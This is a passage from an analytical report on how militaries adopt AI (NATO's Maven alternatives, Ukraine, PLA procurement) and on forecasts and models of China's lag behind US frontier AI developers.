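Several NATO members want to replace Palantir. In April 2026 a French corps commander told C4ISRNET (2026) that a national equivalent of Maven would be available for exercises in September 2027. In June France tried out its own system, Arcadia, at a NATO exercise in Poland, Euronews reported. The Dutch parliament asked for an alternative to Palantir within two years. In July President Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to develop a European system starting from Arcadia (Stanciuc (2026), in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). By September, however, German officials feared that this would replace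 dependence on the United States with dependence on France, according to Stanciuc's *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (2026). Some officials concede that Europe has no exact equivalent of Palantir in scale or operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

The allies also have to agree on when to trust one another's AI. A NATO member may receive an image in which another member's software has labelled a missile launcher. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) said that allies need common standards for documenting how a model was trained and for the confidence level required before anyone acts on its output. In September 2026 CSET concluded that the main obstacles to using such systems in coalitions were political or bureaucratic.

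### Ukraine

Ukraine is far poorer than the United States and had no frontier developer, but it used AI in combat early. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes how Ukraine used a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. This helped its forces locate and strike Russian troops at long range during the liberation of Kherson. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place Ukraine's own system, Delta, in the same class as Maven because it gathers intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets. Many Ukrainian drones also use AI software to steer through jamming.

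The Ukrainian case is good evidence that a poorer state can adopt AI quickly in a war, but it is harder to tell how much the AI achieved. Ukraine adopted it alongside commercial satellites and millions of cheap drones, and there is no comparison like the one between 20 and 2,000 staff to isolate its effect.

### What China's military has tried to buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it sought tools to find American ships and submarines. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. The requests do not show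 what it received or put into service.

CSET found that eleven of the 15 organisations that won the most PLA contracts in the same two years were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. But newer private and commercial suppliers won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutes. The PLA is evidently buying from the civilian AI industry, though many of its requests exclude firms less than three years old.

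The PLA has an advantage in access because most of China's best models are open-weight. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China investigated the PLA's purchases, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the records. In October 2024 a PLA unit wanted models from the Chinese company Zhipu on an office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

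Chinese open-weight models are getting better at military tasks. The House committees cite a September 2026 report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Chinese developers thus seem to have matched Mythos Preview in this one skill well before March 2027, when scaling01 projected they would match its general capability.

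PLA researchers are less sure that the models are ready. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites experts at an army academy who found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones and vehicles. Its V3 model suited them better but reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other researchers complained that the tests used too few samples.

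Some in the PLA also expect AI to make up for officers whose judgement they do not trust, according to Probasco and colleagues. The PLA's newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts it can keep that promise.

### What slows adoption

Data is the best-documented obstacle to adoption. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined the American process for planning air strikes, which takes 72 hours. Software for this kind of scheduling already exists, because delivery companies such as UPS and Amazon solve similar problems, but the Air Force lacks the data to run it. Suppose a target needs four long-range missiles and a squadron has two aircraft that can carry two each. The planner also has to know whether the pilots are qualified to fire them, and that information may be in a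 spreadsheet at the squadron.

Units that hold such files are often reluctant to share them because outsiders may misread the data or find mistakes in it. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing twenty years ago, and in January 2026 the defence secretary had to order it again. The Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that restrictive data rules were still hampering the wider command network that includes Maven.

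Other obstacles follow once the data is available:

- **Secure networks.** American officials must formally authorise software before it runs on a military network, and CSET calls this process a major barrier despite decades of reform. NATO's team says it completed the equivalent step for Maven in under six months, so management can shorten it.
- **Testing.** A model that learned to recognise tanks in European winters may miss them in a desert. It may also report high confidence in a wrong answer, so users can't rely on it to flag its own mistakes.
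- **Trust.** Too much trust is as dangerous as too little. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion, and staff under time pressure may stop checking.
- **Rules for who decides.** If a general approves targets at one meeting a day, software that finds them in seconds saves little time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that faster processes rarely help much unless commanders also change who decides and who checks.

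Law has slowed these systems less than one might expect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets to people. The EU's AI Act exempts systems intended only for military use. The contract terms of one supplier, Anthropic, disrupted American military use of AI more visibly than the directive or the Act did.

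### What could speed it up

Armed forces can save years by buying commercial products, as NATO did. Leading AI companies have relaxed their earlier bans on military use of their models, so small states can license models they could not train themselves. War also speeds adoption, because soldiers find out within days whether a tool works. For this reason, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting new tools into real operations early. China has no such war to learn from, but its many small, short contracts may partly make up for that.

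AI agents could reduce the work of connecting systems. Maven already lets users build functions without writing code, and David expected hundreds of NATO staff to be building applications by the end of 2026. CSIS thinks the Pentagon may also be using coding agents on Maven itself, but neither the government nor its suppliers have confirmed this.

AI agents would help with only part of the data problem. They can turn thousands of slides and spreadsheets into a usable database, which armies have put off doing for decades, but they cannot make a squadron hand over its files.

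### Does cheap prediction make people more important?

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) offers a well-known theory of why armies struggle to benefit from AI. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to a nearby house. Because machine learning makes prediction easier, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to use more of it, and good data and clear judgement to become more valuable as a result, much as cheap cars made good roads more valuable.

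Companies often have plenty of data and a clear goal. A delivery firm, for example, has millions of records and knows that it wants parcels to arrive on time. In war, however, the enemy hides and deceives, situations are often new, and commanders may disagree about the goal. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted that military AI would bring friction and constant controversy, and would make people more important.

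One can object that they were writing about systems that only predict. A modern agent can search for missing data, compare options and explain its reasoning, so it does some of the work they reserved for people. Maven ranks weapons for a strike, and its language models help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. The fall from 2,000 staff to 20 also suggests that armies will need far fewer people, even if those who remain become more valuable.

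Evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours Goldfarb and Lindsay on data, since CSET's researchers found access to data a bigger obstacle than software. The war with Iran supports them on judgement, because American forces had plenty of targets but could not tell from a list of 13,000 whether hitting them would achieve American aims. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an example of the controversy Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted.

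The objection is strongest for routine staff work, where agents will probably take over much of the sorting, checking and drafting. It is weaker for decisions about aims and acceptable risk, because even if agents can one day make those decisions well, an army would still have to choose to let them. The PLA's doubts about its own officers give it an unusual reason to delegate more.

### Who adopted AI sooner or later than expected

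A forecaster who looked only at wealth and compute would have expected the United States first, China second and rich allies next. The record differs in several places:

| State or organisation | Position on wealth and compute | Record of military use | Compared with that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | First in both | First trial of Maven in 2020, every combatant command by early 2026 | As expected |
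| Ukraine | Poor, little compute | Combat use in the war with Russia | Much sooner |
| Israel | Small, no leading developer | Two AI targeting systems, Gospel and Lavender, in combat | Sooner |
| NATO's command | No developer or large data centres of its own | Maven at full technical capability 15 months after purchase | Sooner |
| France | Rich, with the best developer in Europe | Own system still in trials in 2026 | Later |
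| China | Second in compute | Thousands of small purchases, no confirmed use in combat | Perhaps later, but secrecy hides much of the record |

Organisational capital can't explain all of these differences. Ukraine and Israel were at war, which gave them a stronger motive to adopt AI than any peacetime army has. France is late partly by choice, since it could have adopted Maven but preferred a system under its own control.

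A comparison within the American forces isolates the effect of organisation better. The XVIII Airborne Corps and the headquarters that plan air strikes belong to the same rich country and can use the same companies and models. By 2022 the corps had rebuilt its targeting around Maven, but in 2026 the standard air-planning cycle still took 72 hours. Air strikes are harder to plan than artillery fire, which explains some of the difference. Money and compute cannot explain the rest. The clearest remaining obstacle is that hundreds of separate units still keep the necessary data to themselves.

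## Forecasts from analogy and from models of catching up

Armed forces have adopted AI unevenly, much as they adopted strike networks, while companies have matched one another's models within months. Forecasters can project this record forward by comparing AI with similar earlier technologies, or by using a mathematical model of how a follower gains on a leader to estimate how far behind it ends up.

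### Precision strike and AI, part by part

Horowitz and the Gilli brothers disagree about what most slows a technology's spread. Between them, they name cost, civilian or military origin, ease of copying and organisational change. The histories of GPS and the June 2026 export order suggest that the leader's power to deny access also matters.

| | Guided munitions | C4ISR networks | Building a frontier model | Access to one | Use of one |
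|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Low: $3,000 to $27,000 for a guidance kit | Very high: satellites, sensors, staffs | Very high: hundreds of millions of dollars per model, plus a cluster | Low: usage fees, or about $1.3 million for chips | Moderate: mostly staff time and work on data |
| Origin | Military, with civilian parts in small drones | Mostly military | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian software, military data |
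| Ease of copying | Moderate, and rising | Hard | Moderate: methods leak, but chips are scarce | Trivial with published weights; otherwise takes theft | Hard: procedures and practice |
| Organisational change | Small | Large | Small for the state, since firms do the work | Almost none | Large |
| Leader's power to deny it | Weak once several states sell | Strong for satellites and intelligence | Partial, through chips | Total for rented models, none for published weights | Weak, except by cutting access |

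Entry costs for building a frontier model are high, as they were for strike networks, so the table predicts few builders. AI's civilian origin and leaky methods suggest that followers will arrive sooner than they did in precision strike. A forecaster weighing these features might have expected a handful of rich countries to build frontier models, with the later ones several years behind. That forecast would have been roughly right about the number of builders, since only the United States and China build them, but badly wrong about the delay, since China trails by about half a year.

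The table also leaves out how quickly a capability goes out of date. A state that could make laser-guided bombs in 1990 could still make useful ones in 2010, but an AI developer that improves too slowly soon falls behind the frontier, as developers in South Korea and France have. More states make guided weapons each decade, while fewer are near the AI frontier than in 2022. Theories of military diffusion mostly treat adoption as a one-time event, so they don't predict this decline.

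The table predicts that access to AI will spread fast and widely, as access to guided bombs did. It also predicts a risk that buyers of bombs do not face, which is that the seller of a rented model can later withdraw it. Both predictions have come true. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI widely without building leading models, and in June 2026 customers everywhere lost access to Fable 5. Satellite navigation is the closest precedent, but substitutes have arrived much faster in AI. Europe waited 21 years for its own alternative to GPS, while users of American models could immediately download a Chinese model that was some months behind.

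Military use of AI resembles the C4ISR column, so it should spread slowly and unevenly, favouring flexible forces over rich ones. It has spread unevenly, with Ukraine early, France late and American air planners still on a 72-hour cycle, but not always slowly. Nearly twenty years passed between the Assault Breaker tests of 1982 and real-time strikes by armed drones, whereas the XVIII Airborne Corps relied on Maven two years after first testing it. That comparison overstates how quickly AI spread, because Maven works on the video, satellite images and data links that American forces had spent those decades building. A state without the sensors gets much less from the software.

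### Scoring the 2018 scenarios

Anyone can adjust such a table to fit past events. Horowitz's two scenarios are a fairer test because he published them in 2018, before anyone had built a model like GPT-3.

| | If AI spreads fast | If AI stays scarce | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Many countries, perhaps including Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore | The United States, China and Russia | The United States and China |
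| Who drives development | Firms seeking profit | Military research | Firms seeking profit |
| Cost of training a leading model | Within reach of firms in many countries | Beyond firms in most countries | Beyond firms in most countries |
| How rivals catch up | Quick imitation | Theft, or breakthroughs of their own | Quick imitation and their own research |
| Source of military AI | Commercial products | Systems with no civilian equivalent | Commercial models inside specialised military systems |

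The fast scenario was right about who does the work and how quickly rivals follow. The other scenario was nearly right about which countries compete, although Russia has not become a serious contender. AI's commercial origin has mattered a good deal for how quickly others imitate it, but compute costs have mattered more for who can build it.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* considered whether AI competition would resemble the space race, a contest between two governments, or the competition in steel and chemicals around 1900. By 2026 it resembled both, with two main countries, as in the space race, and competing firms, as in the steel industry.

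Horowitz expected states to find a rival's progress in AI inherently difficult to measure, unlike the construction of an aircraft carrier, and so to assume the worst. He was mostly wrong about AI models, since American and British testers can measure a Chinese open-weight model within weeks of its release. His expectation was right for armies, because nobody outside the Chinese military knows which of its thousands of small purchases ended up in service. Horowitz forecast about two decades ahead, so his military forecasts cover another twelve years.

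### Copying and original research

A second approach models the follower directly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI, which depends on how fast the one behind could catch up in secret. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress in a month = its own research + d × (leader's level − follower's level)

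The first term is the progress the follower would make alone. In the full model, this progress speeds up as the follower gets more compute and better models. The second term, which Gan calls diffusion, is what the follower learns from the leader. "Copying" is a clearer name here, and it could include reading published papers, distilling the leader's models and hiring its staff. Each month copying closes a fraction d of the gap, so it contributes a lot when the gap is wide and nothing once the follower has caught up.

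Copying therefore gets harder as a follower nears the leader. If the leader stopped completely, a follower six months behind would need more than six months to catch up, because there would be less to copy each month and it would eventually have to rely on its own research. Gan starts from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that catching up would take about 12 months. To match that judgement, Gan has to assume that the follower closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and owes 81 per cent of its initial progress to copying.

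Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates for China, and they depend heavily on the starting assumptions. In a simpler version with constant research speeds and the same 12 months, copying accounts for 94 per cent of progress if the lag is four months, 80 per cent if it is six, and 58 per cent if it is eight. Nobody has observed the 12 months, because no leader has stopped for that long.

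### A steady lag, simplified

Gan also works out the gap that results if the leader moves at a constant speed, and this leads to a simple formula for the lag. What follows is a simplification, since real progress speeds up and slows down. Suppose the follower's own research runs at a constant share r of the leader's pace, and copying closes a fraction d of the gap each month. Measure the gap in months of the leader's progress. Each month the leader widens the gap by one month, the follower's research narrows it by r, and copying narrows it by d times the lag. The lag stops changing when these balance:

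1 = r + d × lag, so lag = (1 − r) / d

A follower that mostly copies, with r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, has a lag of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 months. A follower that mostly does its own research, with r = 0.65 and d = 0.05, also has a lag of 0.35 / 0.05 = 7 months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months for China between 2023 and 2025, which fits either follower.

| Lag in months | Mostly copies | Mostly does its own research |
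|---|---|---|
| At present | 7 | 7 |
| After its own research pace halves | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| After its rate of copying halves | 14 | 14 |
| After both halve | 17 | 27 |
| Time to draw level if the leader stopped | 12 | 8.6 |

Gan treats hardware restrictions as cuts to the follower's own research, and better security for algorithms as a cut to copying. On this reading, tighter chip controls that halved the follower's own pace would add six and a half months to the researching follower's lag but only one and a half to the copying follower's. An observed lag alone is therefore not enough to estimate the effect of tighter controls or of existing ones. If existing controls have already halved the follower's own pace, without them the copying follower would be four months behind and the researching one would have overtaken the leader.

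The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits export controls with helping American firms establish a seven-month lead. The controls may have helped, but the size of the lead is not evidence that they did.

Halving the follower's pace would also take a severe cut in chips. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for research, so halving the speed means removing three-quarters of that compute. The lag would then change only gradually. A year after the cut, the copying follower would be about 8 months behind and the researching one about 10. Epoch AI's uncertainty about a single model, Kimi K3, spans about four months of progress, so analysts would struggle to tell the two apart by then.

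On the other hand, a shortage of chips probably slows copying too, because even distillation takes compute. Gan's division leaves this out. If tighter controls halved both terms, the copying follower would end up 17 months behind instead of 8.5.

The best evidence on which follower China resembles comes from cases where the leader made copying harder. OpenAI hid its o1 models' full reasoning, yet DeepSeek's R1 surpassed o1-mini within four months. This suggests that DeepSeek had a strong research effort, but R1 is only one model, and DeepSeek could still learn from published papers and from knowing that the approach worked.

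### What could upset the balance

The lag stays steady only if r and d stay constant, and AI that speeds up AI research is the factor most likely to change them. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between when models can automate machine-learning engineering and when they surpass human scientists in every field. Over that period, research becomes ten times as productive for the same compute. The leader needs about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish, so a follower six months behind at the end would not yet have reached the halfway point.

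The lag in months could shrink while the follower fell further behind in capability. If the leader's pace doubled every year and the copying follower kept the same r and d, its lag would settle at about five months instead of seven, but the gap in capability would double every year.

Whether r and d would stay the same is disputed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that a compute advantage compounds. A company with more chips runs more experiments and finds better algorithms, and its better models then help build their successors. If only the leader has those models, r falls and the lag grows. But Anthropic also complains that Chinese laboratories use American models for their own AI research. As long as the leader sells its models to the public, the follower gets some of the speed-up.

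The evidence that AI has sped up research is mixed, and much of it is old for this field. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that AI sped up research by less than the group's scenario *AI 2027* predicted. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project thinks the gain for research as a whole was much smaller, because experiments still have to wait for chips. In June 2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) still described AI that carries out research by itself from start to finish as undemonstrated.

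Chips would limit AI progress even with unlimited talent. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that a thousandfold increase in researchers, each as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold. This estimate weakens the argument that China's larger population will decide the contest, and implies that whoever has the most compute gains the most from automated researchers.

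Recent scores suggest that the frontier has sped up. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) predicted that the next American models, including GPT-6, would restore some distance, and they did. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The best model in late May scored 159.4, so the frontier advanced in about half a year as much as it would have in a year at the earlier trend. Automated research may be part of the reason, as may more compute or the timing of releases. If Chinese progress does not speed up too, the lag will be longer in 2027 than it was in the summer of 2026.

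The same lag will also matter more in some kinds of work than in others. Fogelson and colleagues expect frontier capability to spread in fields where performance has a ceiling and to stay concentrated where it doesn't, and this seems right for armies too. A follower's model can eventually translate intercepted messages about as well as the leader's, but outwitting an adaptive opponent has no such ceiling.

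### Forecasts for China

*Why America Wins* explains why *AI 2027* forecast that China would stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028, even though the United States had about five times as many advanced chips. American companies divide their chips among many projects. In the scenario, China starts to pool its compute in 2026, until a single national effort holds 10 per cent of the world's total, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company.

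The forecast of China's lag has held up fairly well so far, though it was slightly too short. The American records that Chinese models beat in 2026 had stood for five to nine months. The reasoning behind the forecast has held up less well, since several competing Chinese companies have kept pace without pooling their compute. The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, and the group now estimates that lead at zero to two months.

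Anthropic's May 2026 paper forecasts that the United States could lead China by 12 to 24 months in 2028 if it closes the loopholes that let Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models. Otherwise, Anthropic expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind. The company has an interest in these policies because Chinese models compete with its own and, it says, Chinese companies distil its models.

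The steady-lag formula gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's longer lead would require. A follower that copies a tenth of the gap each month can never settle more than ten months behind, even with no research of its own. Chip controls alone could not produce a 12-month lead over such a follower, so Anthropic's policy against distillation would have to work too. If both terms in the formula halved at once, the copying follower's lag would pass 12 months after about 14 months, so cuts in mid-2026 would have produced that lead by about September 2027. The United States restricted rented compute in November, but it has not stopped distillation.

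The Council on Foreign Relations forecast the effects of the opposite policy, warning that looser chip sales could give China a two-to-three-year boost in computing power during 2026 alone. By July American officials were still reporting minimal exports, partly because Beijing held up the imports. The forecast covered American export policy but gave too little weight to whether China would accept the chips.

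*Why America Wins* predicts that China will make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if the controls stay leaky, and by the late 2030s if the United States enforces them well. In August 2026, Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argued that China is instead competing by spreading cheap models that are close to the frontier. If so, a forecast of China's lag in building AI would be a poor guide to the contest over access and use.

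### Markets and forecasting questions

Specific questions about China have produced very different answers, mostly because they define catching up differently. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (2023), a question that dschwarz and will_aldred wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus, drew 136 forecasters, who put the probability at 83 per cent. It resolved as "yes" in May 2024. The question evidently defined "frontier" loosely, because no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023.

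The annual State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard. In July 2026, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* explained that the prediction referred to broad capability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". That autumn the editors counted the prediction as correct because Kimi K3 had ranked first on a leaderboard for building websites. The prediction failed by their own July standard, because this was a lead on one task and not overall, as State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) notes.

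Polymarket traders could bet on a stricter version of this question, whether a Chinese company would top Arena's overall text ranking at any time before the end of 2026. Orrery, a site that tracks such markets, showed a price of 8 cents in mid-May, which implies a probability of about 8 per cent. Struct's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31* recorded only 195 traders and a total volume of about $25,000, so a few people could have moved the price. When the State of AI Report last updated its July page, no Chinese model had taken and held first place.

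Other forecasts give dates. The forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors large-scale risks, were asked when China would have a model at the level of Mythos. Their average date was 15 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028. That range spans two years even though Mythos already existed. A projection by scaling01 from trend lines gave March 2027, which is within Sentinel's range. One Sentinel forecaster noted that the trend pointed to China reaching that level, but that it might not have enough chips.

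Forecasters may have been too optimistic about China's own chips. In September 2025, Metaculus had a community forecast of whether Chinese firms, if they trained a frontier model before 2027, would train one mainly on Chinese chips. In *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025), 84 forecasters gave a 44 per cent chance that this forecast would be above 85 per cent a week later, which suggests that it was already close to that. Meituan has since claimed to have trained a large model on Chinese chips. But Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek, a stronger developer, used banned American chips for its latest model as of May 2026.

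### How earlier forecasts fared

Some of the best-known forecasts come from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027, an intense race between the United States and China, and the decline of openly published models. Commenters on *How did Leo do* (2026), a review produced largely with Claude, disagreed about the race. One saw no sign of it, since Chinese companies mostly distilled American models. Another replied that those companies looked much more competitive than in 2024, but agreed that China's spending was small and that Beijing was obstructing chip imports. A third person, who keeps a running scorecard, marked the forecast about open models wrong because the best ones were only three to six months behind. That mistake matters most for access, because the essay dealt with keeping model weights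 secret but did not foresee that a rival would publish its own.

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It correctly predicted that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, though DeepSeek's R1 did so by only 79.8 to 79.2 per cent on one mathematics contest. It wrongly predicted that states unable to build their own AI would adopt "AI neutrality" as a foreign policy. None of its nine predictions for 2027 concerns China, but one is that hackers will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model.

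Expert surveys have mostly covered AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a panel surveyed in November and December 2025. Its published highlights cover coding tests, hiring and data centres but not when China might catch up. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers, but the experts had still expected it to take years longer.

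Other forecasts were more accurate or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace that *AI 2027* had predicted.

Forecasts of the lag between countries have been more accurate than some forecasts of the speed of AI progress, perhaps because the steady-lag formula does not include the leader's pace. A forecaster can therefore misjudge how fast AI is advancing and still be nearly right about how many months China is behind. Speed still matters for how long the American compute advantage lasts. The AI Futures Project concedes that China will be in a strong position if explosive progress arrives only in the 2030s.
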